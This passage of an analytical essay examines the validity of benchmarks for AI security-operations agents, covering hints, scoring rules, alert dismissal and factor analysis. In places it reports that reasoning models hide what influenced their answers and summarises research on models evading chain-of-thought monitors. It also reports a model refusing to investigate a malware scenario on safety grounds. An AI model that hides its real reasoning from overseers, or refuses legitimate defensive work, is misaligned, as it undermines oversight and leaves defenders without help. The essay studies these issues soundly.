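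They don't report how much these changes affected scores overall, but they describe two examples with opposite effects. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to name the address behind a port scan, it looked at which machines had exchanged traffic and named the wrong one. When asked only whether a scan had occurred, it counted connections to each port and found the right address. The vaguer question apparently led it to reason about what a scan looks like.

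In the other example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to search a copy of a computer's memory for the address of a PHP file that the attacker had visited. The original wording included the word "PHP", which in effect gave the model a search term. It searched the memory for ".php" and found the address. When the new wording mentioned only "a file", the model searched for programs and compressed archives, found nothing, and gave up. Models often take different routes when they repeat a task, so single runs like these illustrate how hints might work but can't show how much they matter.

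Jajodia and colleagues also asked 14 security researchers and professionals whether the new questions were closer to real investigations. Those with less than a year in a SOC gave an average rating of 3.35 out of 4, and the more experienced group gave 3.22. These ratings suggest that the new wording is more realistic, but they don't measure its effect on scores.

Some questions still contain hints. An agent asked "Is there any evidence of port scanning?" knows to look for port scanning, and the answer is always yes because the original exercise assumed the scan had happened. Agents would have to be more careful if the benchmark also included questions about scans and thefts that never happened. Jajodia and colleagues accept that the investigations are still guided, but argue that junior analysts also work from specific questions. That defence is reasonable for a test of junior skills.

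ExCyTIn-Bench has a different problem, because its questions come from the same alert records that the agent can search. Each question starts from one alert and asks for an entity linked to another alert. The generator chooses the background entities and the answer to be as far apart as possible in the graph of alerts and entities. An LLM then writes the question and a reference solution that follows the shortest path through the graph.

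Every answer therefore appears in the alert records, whether or not it also appears in the raw logs of logins, emails and programs. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving GPT-4o different parts of the database. They first used the logs from one attack at a time, then a continuous record of all eight attacks over 44 days. The table shows the average reward.

| What GPT-4o could search | Logs of one attack | All 44 days |
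|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Removing the alerts reduced GPT-4o's reward on single attacks by about a fifth, so most of its success did not depend on finding the answer in an alert. In one published example, it reached the answer through login and email records, a longer route than the reference solution. This is fairly good evidence that the benchmark tests some real searching.

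Taking away the raw logs raised the reward by more than three quarters, whereas a SOC analyst who lost every login and email record would be much worse off. Wu and colleagues expected the increase, since the questions come from the alerts and everything else acts as noise. It also means that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right table. When they added a hint to use the alert tables as a reference, GPT-4o-mini's reward rose from 0.165 to 0.290, although GPT-4o's rose only from 0.260 to 0.273.

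GPT-4o's reward fell only from 0.260 to 0.248 when it was given the full 44-day database, even though a much longer period should be much harder to search. Wu and colleagues explain that the questions often mention when something happened, a further hint that lets the agent ignore most of the extra weeks. An analyst looking for an intruder nobody has noticed doesn't have a date to narrow the search.

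The best model in the paper's main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, earned an average reward of 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The experiment with missing tables used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger model might go straight to the alert tables and lose much more reward without them, or it might equally be better at working from raw logs. Repeating the experiment with a current model would be cheap and would show which is true.

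### Choosing, answering and hunting

CyberSOCEval lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. General knowledge can help the model do this. Ransomware often deletes backups, for instance, so a model might tick "deletes backup copies" without reading the recording of what the program did.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the test even harder. With five options there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible non-empty sets, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. A score of 59% could therefore come from a model that is nearly always right about each fact, or from one that knows a lot about malware in general but reads the evidence carelessly.

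Guided questions don't offer a list of answers to choose from, but how the agent receives them still affects the score. SIABench's agent normally gets one question at a time. When Jajodia and colleagues gave it all the questions about an incident at once, GPT-5's average on network investigations fell from 88.4% to 74.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 50.6% to 29.7%. The evidence and questions were the same, so this is one of the few direct measurements of a format effect in blue-team testing. Giving the questions one at a time, in order, breaks the investigation into steps for the agent, and working out those steps is part of an experienced analyst's job.

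A test's required format can also lower an agent's score. OpenAI's o3-mini often failed to call its tools correctly until Jajodia and colleagues changed the prompt, and o1-mini needed extra instructions about the answer format in ExCyTIn-Bench. In both cases a low score would have reflected the instructions more than the agent's security skills. Database queries also matter a great deal in ExCyTIn-Bench. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 across models between the share of queries that ran successfully and the average reward. Agents had to discover the structure of the tables, whereas analysts don't have to relearn their own company's database for every investigation.

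The Cyber Defense Benchmark gives agents no question, answer options or starting alert. Chona and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the best model they tested flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. That is far below their pass mark for unsupervised work, but a model can miss most of an attack's events and still detect the attack. For example, if an attack leaves 50 malicious log records, an agent might find two of them, identify the infected machine and explain what the attacker did there. It would have found only 4% of the events, but a SOC could use its report to start containing the attack.

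The low figure is still worth taking seriously, because hunting with no starting point is a real part of the job, and an agent that overlooks most of the malicious events may not realise how far the attacker got. Researchers could also count how many attacks the agent noticed at all, to find out how much of the failure comes from the demand for exact timestamps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show why scores from different tests can't be compared directly. The model judged 96 of SIABench's 100 balanced alerts correctly. In the 25 guided investigations, it answered 81.7% of the questions on average, but got every question right in only 8. On ExCyTIn-Bench, its average reward was 0.487. These scores don't show that the model is twice as good at triage as at investigation, because a coin toss would earn 50% on the balanced alerts and almost nothing on ExCyTIn-Bench, even with its partial credit.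 The tests also differ in their evidence and harness.

### Controls that would isolate the format

To measure the effect of format alone, researchers would have to keep the incident, model and tools the same and change only the question. They could test an agent on three versions of one intrusion: one with a list of possible entry points, one with an open question about the entry point, and one with only access to the logs. If the agent found the entry point 90% of the time with the list and 20% without any question, the gap would show how much it relies on being told what to look for. Each version would need a fresh run so that the agent couldn't carry over what it had learned.

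Every triage benchmark could easily report the scores of three simple programs: one that dismisses every alert, one that escalates every alert, and one that looks only at the rule number. For a fair comparison with the agents, researchers should build the third program's list of suspicious rules from one scenario and test it on another. If that program still scores as well as the agent, the benchmark needs harder alerts. If it fails where the agent succeeds, that is good evidence the agent uses more than the rule number.

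Researchers can test for memory and for hints at the same time by withholding the evidence. If an agent answers 90% of the questions correctly with the logs and 40% without them, at least 50 percentage points of its score depend on the logs. The other 40 are uncertain, because an agent that can guess an answer might also be able to find it in the logs. Researchers could remove those questions or report them separately. The same test would work for CyberSOCEval if the model were given the answer options without the malware recording, and for SOC-bench if Mouse were run with empty logs.

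Altering the facts is more work but gives clearer results. If the logs for Mouse showed a theft of 40 gigabytes, an agent that reported 100 would almost certainly be repeating news coverage of the real attack, while an answer of 55 would suggest a mistake in reading the logs. Chona and colleagues already do something similar by shifting the times and disguising the names in their recordings. For SOC-bench, the new volume would have to agree across the network traffic, the firewall logs and the records on each machine, or the agent would find contradictions that no real attack would leave. The change would also mean relaxing the requirement that the data strictly follow the Colonial Pipeline attack, a rule Cai and colleagues adopted to keep the benchmark realistic.

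## Does a correct answer show that the agent investigated?

Researchers can remove from a benchmark only the shortcuts they have noticed. They can also examine directly how an agent reaches its answers, which the substantive aspect of Messick's framework covers. An agent that answers benchmark questions correctly for the wrong reasons may make mistakes in a SOC, and without human reviewers nobody would notice them.

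### Observing people and agents at work

Researchers can observe how people reach an answer in several ways. In a think-aloud study, an analyst says whatever comes to mind while working on an alert, and researchers compare the transcript with the steps they expected. Eye tracking records which parts of the screen the analyst looks at. Someone who closes an alert without looking at the source address can't have used it. Response times are easier to collect. If a candidate correctly answers a question about a two-page log in four seconds, that suggests they guessed or remembered the answer.

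People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no.

The harness can log every search an agent runs and every result it gets. Response times are less informative for agents than for people because they depend on the hardware, but other evidence about how an agent investigated is much easier to collect.

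| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which searches the agent ran, and in what order | Whether the results affected the answer |
| Records returned | What information reached the model | Whether the model used it |
| Cited evidence | Which records the agent offers in support of its conclusion | Whether it looked for records that would contradict it |
| Written reasoning | How the model explains its answer | Whether that explanation is the real one |

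Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles a think-aloud transcript, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A triage agent could likewise infer its verdict from the number of the detection rule, then write a convincing explanation that cites source addresses and timing instead.

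Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, its reasoning was much more likely to reveal what it was doing. Following an intruder through several log tables probably takes such steps, but a yes-or-no verdict on one alert may not. So written reasoning is probably better evidence about long investigations than about triage. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

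Researchers can answer some of the questions that the logs leave open by running an experiment. For example, an agent might dismiss an alert and write that a maintenance record explains the activity. Researchers could delete the record and run the agent again. If it still dismisses the alert, the record wasn't necessary for the verdict, even though the agent had cited it as the reason.

### SOC-bench's rule against marking procedure

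Cai and colleagues conclude that the rating system "must not take any problem-solving procedures into consideration". They base this on the third of their five design principles, that AI systems could go beyond mimicking humans.

There are good reasons for this rule. An analyst may sample a long log and follow whatever looks odd, whereas an agent can read every line. A marking scheme that rewarded the analyst's sequence of steps would penalise the agent for using a better method, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Marks for procedure can also reward routine steps that contribute nothing to the investigation. On SIR-Bench, Begimher and colleagues measured the share of expected forensic tools that their agent used for each type of attack, and the agent scored 100% in every category. Because an agent can call a tool without learning anything from it, they made this measure optional and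 gave more weight to what the agent found.

A scoring rule needn't stop researchers from studying the logs separately. The substantive aspect of construct validity doesn't require an agent to imitate an analyst, but any investigator, human or not, has to use evidence that bears on the question and search the places where signs of an attack would be.

SOC-bench collects some evidence of this kind, because most of its tasks require the agent to cite records. In Goat, the file-forensics task, a claim earns nothing unless graders can find the record it cites, and the agent loses two points if it justifies an earlier claim with a record from a later stage. In Fox, the early-detection task, a correct conclusion earns three points with solid evidence and two with thin evidence. Panda, the containment task, awards 40 of the 100 points at each stage for reasoning and evidence, and deducts 20 if they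 are unclear or unsupported. Only Mouse, the data-theft task, requires no evidence.

These requirements make guessing much harder, provided graders also check whether the records support the conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues give an example from AIDA, their multi-agent design, in which one agent proposes a verdict and others review it. The proposing agent recommended escalating an alert about a mail login, with a stated confidence of 0.95. It cited seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes. The logins were real, but a mail program produces the same pattern when it reconnects, and the reviewing agents correctly overruled the proposal.

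Citations help least when the right conclusion is that nothing happened. An agent that reports a data theft can cite the transfer, but one that reports no theft may have no single record to cite. Its conclusion depends on having searched in the right places, so somebody has to check the searches. This problem arises in SOC-bench, because doing nothing can be the right answer in Panda. It arises constantly in triage, where most alerts are harmless and the agent has to justify closing them.

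### How agents close alerts on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues studied this question using the logs of 6,235 investigations, in which five agent designs using GPT-4.1 each handled the same 1,247 alerts. Two separately written programs checked the logs for whether the agent had retrieved any records, and their results matched in every case.

The agents were far more likely to dismiss attack alerts when their searches found nothing. ReAct, the design that alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For the single-pass design, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other three designs each dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when no search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent chose the wrong time window or search term, but none of the five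 designs checked whether it had searched enough.

Final scores largely hide this fault. After searches that returned nothing, the five designs together correctly dismissed 937 benign alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attack alerts:

937 / (937 + 211) = 81.6% correct

Of the 1,247 alerts, 1,022 (82.0%) were benign, so someone who closed alerts at random would have been right as often as the agents were. The empty searches gave the agents no useful grounds for closing any alert, and their 937 correct answers came from the high proportion of benign alerts.

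Dismissals that followed a successful search were more accurate. All five designs dismissed the same 879 benign alerts, which gives at least 5 × 879 = 4,395 correct dismissals. At least 4,395 − 937 = 3,458 of them came after a search that returned something, as did 391 of the wrong dismissals. Dismissals after a successful search were therefore right at least about 90% of the time.

The same bad habit would seem even more accurate in a real SOC. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, an agent that closed alerts at random would be right about 99.9% of those it closed. A supervisor who checked a few dozen of them would probably find no mistakes.

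The association in the logs doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals, because alerts with few related records may be harder to judge. One comparison suggests that the search results matter more than the design. On the 120 attack alerts for which both designs retrieved records, the single-pass design escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often. To test the cause, researchers could replace the records a search returns with an empty result and see whether the verdict changes.

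Asking an agent to check its own work didn't help. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises its first decision and may revise it. It changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases it had retrieved no new record, so it was usually reinterpreting what it had already seen. False alarms rose from 8 to 65. The checking step in chain-of-verification also did more harm than good, but its errors were mostly missed attacks. It turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A step called "verification" in an agent's log is therefore not proof that the agent verified anything.

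A wrongly dismissed alert may never get another look, so an agent should gather at least as much evidence before closing an alert as before escalating it. Most of the designs gathered less evidence before closing. The table shows the average number of searches that returned records. The figures for Self-Consistency are higher because it runs three investigations and takes a majority vote.

| Design | Before dismissing | Before escalating |
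|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Refine | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-verification | 1.68 | 2.55 |
| Self-Consistency | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| AIDA | 2.78 | 1.93 |

The single-pass design showed no difference. AIDA reversed the pattern, as Tsegai and colleagues designed it to, and always retrieved at least one record before deciding an attack alert. This is better evidence of investigation than its high score, which a simple program could beat by looking up rule numbers.

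AIDA's logs also show that its Judge did very little when run with GPT-4.1. It never ordered a further round of investigation on any of the 1,247 alerts. It overruled the proposed verdict 31 times, each time correctly preventing the escalation of a harmless alert. It therefore never stopped the first agent from dismissing an attack, although preventing such dismissals was a main purpose of the design.

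Counting successful searches also has limits. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one attack after searching for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, so it counted as successful even though the agent learned nothing new.

### Did the agent find anything beyond the alert?

SIR-Bench is meant to measure what an agent learns by investigating. To catch alert parroting, where an agent just rewords the alert, Begimher and colleagues count a finding as new only if the alert doesn't contain it, it is independent evidence for or against an attack, and the agent had to query a tool to discover it. If the alert reports stolen credentials, for example, a new finding might be that someone used them to open particular storage folders and send the contents to an outside address. An agent that only rewords the alert gets no credit for new findings,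 even if its verdict is correct.

This respects the principle behind SOC-bench, because it judges results and leaves the agent free to work in its own way. The difficulty lies in deciding whether a finding in the agent's report matches one on the engineers' list. Begimher and colleagues first tried an LLM for this, but people often disagreed with its decisions. They chose ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its common form, if that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is:

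ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

SIR-Bench counts a reported finding as a match if its word-overlap score against the engineers' finding is above 0.42. Suppose the engineers' finding is "the attacker created a new user account". A report that "the attacker created no new user account" shares six words with it in order, so it scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 0.86 and counts as a match, although it means the opposite. "A fresh login was set up by the intruder" means nearly the same as the engineers' finding but shares only one word in order, so it scores 2 × 1 / (7 + 9) = 0.13 and fails.

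These examples are invented, and real reports may seldom contain such cases. The overlap measure agreed with human judgements 91.3% of the time. But Begimher and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.42 because it gave the highest agreement with those judgements, so agreement on new reports could well be lower. The coverage measure also doesn't penalise invented findings. An agent that knows what thieves usually do with stolen credentials could list the typical steps and score some matches without running a search.

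The published figures are also inconsistent. The agent's coverage of the expected new findings is reported as 41.9% across all attack cases, but that is also the figure for unauthorised access, the best of the four categories. The other three are 35.7%, 25.2% and 18.0%, so the overall average must be lower. Weighting each category by its number of attack cases gives about 33.9%. The reported share of cases with five or more new findings is 68.4%, while the share with three or more is 64.6%, which is impossible because every case with five findings also has three. The category figures imply about 44.8% for five or more. Without a correction, readers can't tell which numbers are wrong, so neither the totals nor these recalculated averages are a sound basis for judging how deeply the agent investigates.

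The design is still worth keeping, and SIR-Bench already contains the data needed to improve it. For each expected finding, the engineers recorded evidence such as the identifiers of the relevant log events. If the agent had to cite an event for every finding, graders could check each citation against this evidence and the agent's search log. They would depend much less on matching words, and an agent that guessed a finding would have no event to cite for it.

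### Traces that no alert mentions

Wang and colleagues designed SecRespond so that only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions on each machine trigger alerts. The other 60% to 70% change files or settings on the disk without triggering any. An agent that only follows up the alerts will miss much of the attack, so an agent's report gives some indication of how widely it searched.

In the SSH-Miner scenario, an attacker guesses a weak password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, and sets up several ways to keep control of the machine. One of these, a scheduled task, raised an alert, and all 23 models found it. Another is a line in a start-up file that runs whenever the administrator opens a command shell. Wang and colleagues class it as silent, and 15 of the 23 models missed it completely. Almost every model also missed the leftovers of the attacker's password-guessing tool.

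Across all ten machines, the models earned an average of 75.4% of the detection marks for malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an attacker keep access after a reboot or clean-up. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents frequently overlook silent traces and rarely search the whole machine. But they don't report a separate score for silent traces, and some persistence mechanisms did raise alerts, so these averages don't show what share of the silent traces the agents missed.

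The agents easily found some traces that had raised no alert. In the Redis-RCE scenario, the attacker uses an unprotected database to plant a login key in the administrator's account. The only two alerts concerned a remote command session and its network connection, yet every model found the key. Planting a key is a well-known way to attack this database, so a model that recognised the entry point would know where to look next. Agents also did far better than a conventional disk scanner, which earned 2.1% of the marks for persistence mechanisms. The agents clearly do investigate, but they tend to follow the leads they are given.

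The three LLM judges see only the agent's reports, and their instructions forbid credit for anything it "probably checked but didn't report". This is fair, since a colleague couldn't act on an unreported finding either. But a low score may then come from a narrow search, a failure to recognise what the search turned up, or a careless write-up, and only the agent's logs could show which.

One experiment suggests that narrow searching explains part of the problem. Wang and colleagues gave several models general investigation routines from a working incident-response team, with no information about the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. Once told to search more systematically, the model could evidently recognise many of the traces it had missed. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points in one scenario and 11 in another.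 Wang and colleagues think it probably stopped at the end of the listed routines, although the attacker had left traces elsewhere.

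## Can the task scores be added into one measure of ability?

The method used to combine task scores can change which agent looks best, even if every correct answer came from a genuine investigation. The structural aspect of Messick's framework concerns whether that method matches how the ability being measured works.

### Totals and minimums

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) describes two ways of combining results. Under compensatory scoring, candidates pass on their total, so a strong result in one part makes up for a weak one elsewhere. Under conjunctive scoring, they must pass every part.

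Requiring a passing total score can lead to very different decisions from requiring a pass on every task. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, tested 13 trainee surgeons on eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on their total score, but only one passed all eight procedures. Only four passed the emergency operation on an injured liver, so at least five of the nine had failed it. A hospital can supervise trainees in the operations they haven't mastered, but a SOC can't do this for an agent if its analysts no longer take part in decisions.

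When an agent responds to an intrusion, the value of each step often depends on the steps before it. An agent that notices ransomware two hours late may choose the right servers to isolate, but the attackers may already have encrypted them.

Separate task scores don't show how often an agent handles a whole incident correctly. Suppose an agent detects 95% of attacks in time, finds the entry point in 90% and chooses the right containment in 80%. Its average score is 88%. If each failure is in a different incident, 5 + 10 + 20 = 35% of incidents contain a failure, and the agent gets everything right in 65%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it gets everything right in 80%. To find the true figure, researchers have to run all three tasks on the same incidents and count the incidents with no failures.

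A strict conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every task, doesn't quite fit either. An agent that disconnects a whole office may stop an attack without knowing how it began, and one mislabelled file rarely matters. Such a rule can also produce unreliable decisions. Möltner and colleagues studied 147 medical students who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 means no measurement error. Yet they estimated that the combined decision would match the students' true standing with a kappa of only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Few students failed, and rare failures are hard to identify reliably. If students could retake each part twice without learning anything new, about half of those below the standard would pass. A vendor that reran the failed parts of a benchmark until its agent passed would benefit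 in the same way.

For a SOC, a mixed rule seems best. It would require a minimum score on each task where failure ruins the response, such as detection and containment, and let high scores on the other tasks offset low ones.

### SOC-bench's points

Cai and colleagues give each of SOC-bench's five tasks its own scoreboard and don't propose an overall total. Two of the scoreboards use rings, as on an archery target, so closer answers earn more points. In Fox, the early-detection task, an answer in the right direction but without specifics earns one point out of three. In Goat, the forensics task, naming the right encrypted file earns two points, naming only the right directory earns one, and naming only the right machine earns half a point.

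| Task | How the agent earns points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Fox, early detection | Up to 3 points per stage for each of three outcomes; 100 over the whole incident | None |
| Goat, file forensics | 100 per checkpoint: 40 for encrypted files, 25 for damage to each machine, 15 for tampering with backups, 10 for the responsible process, 10 for a summary | For false, unsupported, contradictory or repeated claims, some with a cap |
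| Mouse, data theft | Five answers worth 20 each | None |
| Tiger, tracing the attack | 15 for relevant data sources, 35 for the attack graph, 50 for the entry point | 1 to 25 per error |
| Panda, containment | Up to 100 per stage: 20 for actions, 40 for targets, 40 for reasoning | 20 for each part that is wrong, plus a penalty for traps; the minimum is −80 |

Adding the raw scores would make no sense, because Fox has a maximum of 100 points for the whole incident and Panda has a maximum of 100 for each half-hour stage. Fox's points imply 13 stages, and if Panda has the same number, it could add up to 1,300 points to the total. Rescaling every task to 100 would give them equal maximum scores, but analysing the data theft would then count as much as stopping the attack.

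Even one task's total can hide a disastrous delay. Suppose an agent earns nothing on Fox for the first four stages and full marks for the other nine. If the points are spread evenly over the stages, it scores 100 × 9/13 ≈ 69, although it was two hours late. It could then earn full marks on Panda in every remaining stage, because the attack is recorded and the delay doesn't change it.

Some of the deductions are also too weak. In Goat, an agent loses one point for each false claim, up to 20% of the available marks, which is eight of the 40 points for encrypted files. After eight false claims there, it can make more without losing further points, until a separate penalty for submitting far too many claims applies. In Tiger, the published table lists deductions for wrong entries in the attack graph but none for missing ones. Taken literally, the table would let an agent that named one machine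 correctly and stopped keep all 35 points. Cai and colleagues presumably don't intend this, and they could fix it by awarding points for each correct entry.

Panda's scoring lets good writing make up for a dangerous mistake. An agent that chooses the right kind of action but names the wrong servers could still earn 20 − 20 + 40 = 40 points if it argues for the action well. In a real company, disconnecting the wrong servers might be worse than doing nothing. Requiring a minimum mark for targets would stop a well-written argument from offsetting this mistake.

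### The weight that decides who wins

SIR-Bench shows how much can depend on one number. Begimher and colleagues report that their agent detected 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, for a combined score of 0.942. With D for the share of attacks detected and R for the share of false alarms rejected, the formula they print is:

score = 10 × D × R / (9 × D + R)

Dividing top and bottom by D × R gives an equivalent form that makes the weights easier to see:

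score = 10 / (9/R + 1/D)

The printed formula gives nine times as much weight to rejecting false alarms (R) as to detection (D). The text describes the opposite weighting, which requires 9 × R + D in the denominator. The table compares both weightings and an equal weighting for the agent and human analysts. Begimher and colleagues put experienced analysts at 85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection, and the table uses the midpoints of those ranges.

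| | D | R | Nine times the weight on detection | Equal weight | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.971 | 0.734 | 0.941 | 0.836 | 0.752 |
| Analysts | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

The reported scores, 0.942 for the agent and about 0.86 for analysts, match the version of the formula that favours detection, so the printed formula is almost certainly a misprint. Applied as written, it would put the analysts slightly ahead. The agent's lead is still fairly robust, disappearing only if rejecting false alarms gets about four fifths of the weight. However, the analysts' figures come from everyday operations rather than the same 794 cases, so this is not a direct comparison.

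Begimher and colleagues give two reasons for favouring detection. A missed attack does more harm than a false alarm, and an agent that dismisses a real attack is more likely to have reasoned superficially or invented something. Both reasons support giving detection a higher weight, but neither justifies the number nine specifically. The second also concerns diagnosing a model's faults, which has little to do with how much an error harms a SOC.

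The number of extra false alarms for each extra attack caught depends on how common attacks are, which the formula leaves out. In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are real attacks. In a SOC with one attack in every 1,000 alerts, the agent would catch 0.096 more attacks per 1,000 alerts than the analysts and raise 16 more false alarms, or roughly 170 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Many SOCs would accept that, but one with two analysts on duty might not.

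A heavy weight on detection also hides poor performance on false alarms. In cases involving malicious files, the agent rejected only 47.8% of false alarms, yet its combined score was 0.891, higher than the analysts' 0.86. Its best combined score, 0.958, was for password attacks, where it rejected 61.0%. The weight can also hide an error in the data. The four categories' rejection rates, weighted by number of cases, average 68.6%, not the reported 73.4%, but using the lower figure reduces the combined score only from 0.941 to 0.932. Reporting D and R separately would avoid these problems and let each SOC decide how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms.

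### Ten machines, nine reports

In SecRespond, an agent can earn up to three points for detection at each checkpoint by finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and attributing it to the right cause. It can earn up to two for planning, if the proposed fix is correct and complete. Wang and colleagues turn these points into percentages, average them for each machine and then average the results across machines. Claude Opus 4.7 came first of the 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning.

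That result leaves out one machine. In the NPM-Worm scenario, a malicious software package steals credentials and spreads, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt to investigate it on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues say so in a note and average its other nine results. If the refusal counts as zero, the detection score becomes:

(9 × 79.0 + 0) / 10 = 71.1

Planning falls to 59.2 in the same way, and the mean of the two falls from 72.4 to 65.1. The lower mean moves the model from first place to seventh, behind Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7 Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

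Both calculations are legitimate. The higher score shows how well Claude Opus 4.7 did on the nine machines it investigated. It did better on those than any other model, none of which averages above 68%. The lower score shows how much of the whole job it completed, which matters more for the autonomy claim. A refusal is easy to notice, and a SOC could pass the case to another model. But somebody would have to build and test that arrangement, and its score would measure the two models together.

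The averages also hide smaller failures. With 280 checkpoints on ten machines, each machine has about 28, so missing one entirely lowers that machine's score by about 3.6 percentage points, whether the agent missed a harmless leftover file or the back door the attacker will use to return. Wang and colleagues report that no model completely detected and fixed the problems on any machine. If a machine counted only when every problem on it was detected and fixed, all 23 models would score zero out of ten.

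That rule would be too harsh, because some checkpoints concern general security settings that the attacker never used. A more useful rule would count the machines on which the agent found and closed every way the attacker could get back in. To apply it, experts would only have to mark which existing checkpoints are critical.

### One ability or several?

On average, the 23 models scored 67.5% for detection and 47.2% for planning. The gap between the two scores ranged from 8.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 34.7 for GPT-5.5. Averaging the scores makes some different models look alike. GPT-5.4 Pro (72.5% for detection, 40.7% for planning) and Kimi K2.5 (62.1% and 50.7%) have almost the same mean, at 56.6% and 56.4%, but GPT-5.4 Pro would be more useful to a team that plans its own repairs because it scored higher for detection.

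Wang and colleagues also sort the checkpoints into five dimensions. The table shows the averages across all 23 models, with the best detector in each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Detection | Planning | Best at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion entities | Malicious files, processes and network addresses | 75.4% | 46.7% | Qwen3.7 Plus, 88.4% |
| Persistence mechanisms | Changes that keep the attacker's access | 58.8% | 36.7% | Qwen3.7 Max, 79.0% |
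| Baseline risks | Weak settings and passwords | 69.1% | 55.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84.2% |
| Vulnerability risks | Flawed software | 63.3% | 50.7% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86.7% |
| Investigation and response quality | Reconstructing the attack, honesty, checking that fixes work | 59.9% | 31.8% | GLM-5.1, 75.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest overall detection score, but it is not the best detector on any single dimension, and a different model is best on each. Models are better at planning standard repairs, such as installing an update or changing a default password, than at planning how to remove everything an attacker left behind. They also rarely suggest checking whether a fix worked or whether the business's services still run.

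Experts chose these five dimensions, which doesn't show that they are five separate abilities. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, name factor analysis as relevant evidence on how a scoring system relates to the structure of an ability. Kearns gives the latent factor model, which extends the psychologists' equation for one ability to several:

x = Lf + e

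For SecRespond, x could be a model's ten scores, two for each dimension, and f a smaller set of underlying abilities. L holds the loadings, and e is the error in each score. If one ability accounted for nearly all the differences between models, a single total would lose little information. If two abilities were needed to explain the differences, such as finding problems and fixing them, researchers should report two scores.

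The published results allow only a rough check of whether the scores measure one ability. Across the 23 models, overall detection and planning scores correlate at 0.80, so they share 0.80² = 64% of their variation. Some of this overlap arises because an agent can't plan the removal of something it never found, so the high correlation is weak evidence for a single ability.

The remaining variation is hard to interpret because the models come from only eight families. The four GPT models average 67.5% for detection, the same as the whole group, but only 36.8% for planning. They may be weak at fixing things, or they may tend to write short plans. Wang and colleagues gave several models general response routines that included report templates. These raised GPT-5.4's planning score on the SSH-Miner machine from 26% to 83%. The model may have learned what to do, or only what the graders wanted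 it to write.

Even with 23 independent AI models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 would run from 0.58 to 0.91. If related models carried only as much information as seven independent ones, it would run from 0.12 to 0.97. A two-factor model of the ten scores requires estimating 31 numbers: 20 loadings, 10 error terms and one correlation between the factors. An earlier factor analysis that Kearns reviews used 29 AI models and fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The paper attributed the poor fit to the small sample.

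Kearns had far more data, with results from 4,395 AI models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. The standard statistical model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the factors accounted for. Kearns regards this factor as mostly a stand-in for the size of the AI model. The alternative statistical model includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

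That argument is only partly convincing. A version with the S-shaped relationship but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve probably explains most of the result. The improvement in predicting unseen sets of puzzles also wasn't statistically significant. The number of "abilities" that a factor analysis finds can therefore depend heavily on its assumptions, even with thousands of models. Blue-team researchers have little basis yet for claiming that one number measures SOC ability, so they have good reason to publish every task score.

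### Contestants as judges

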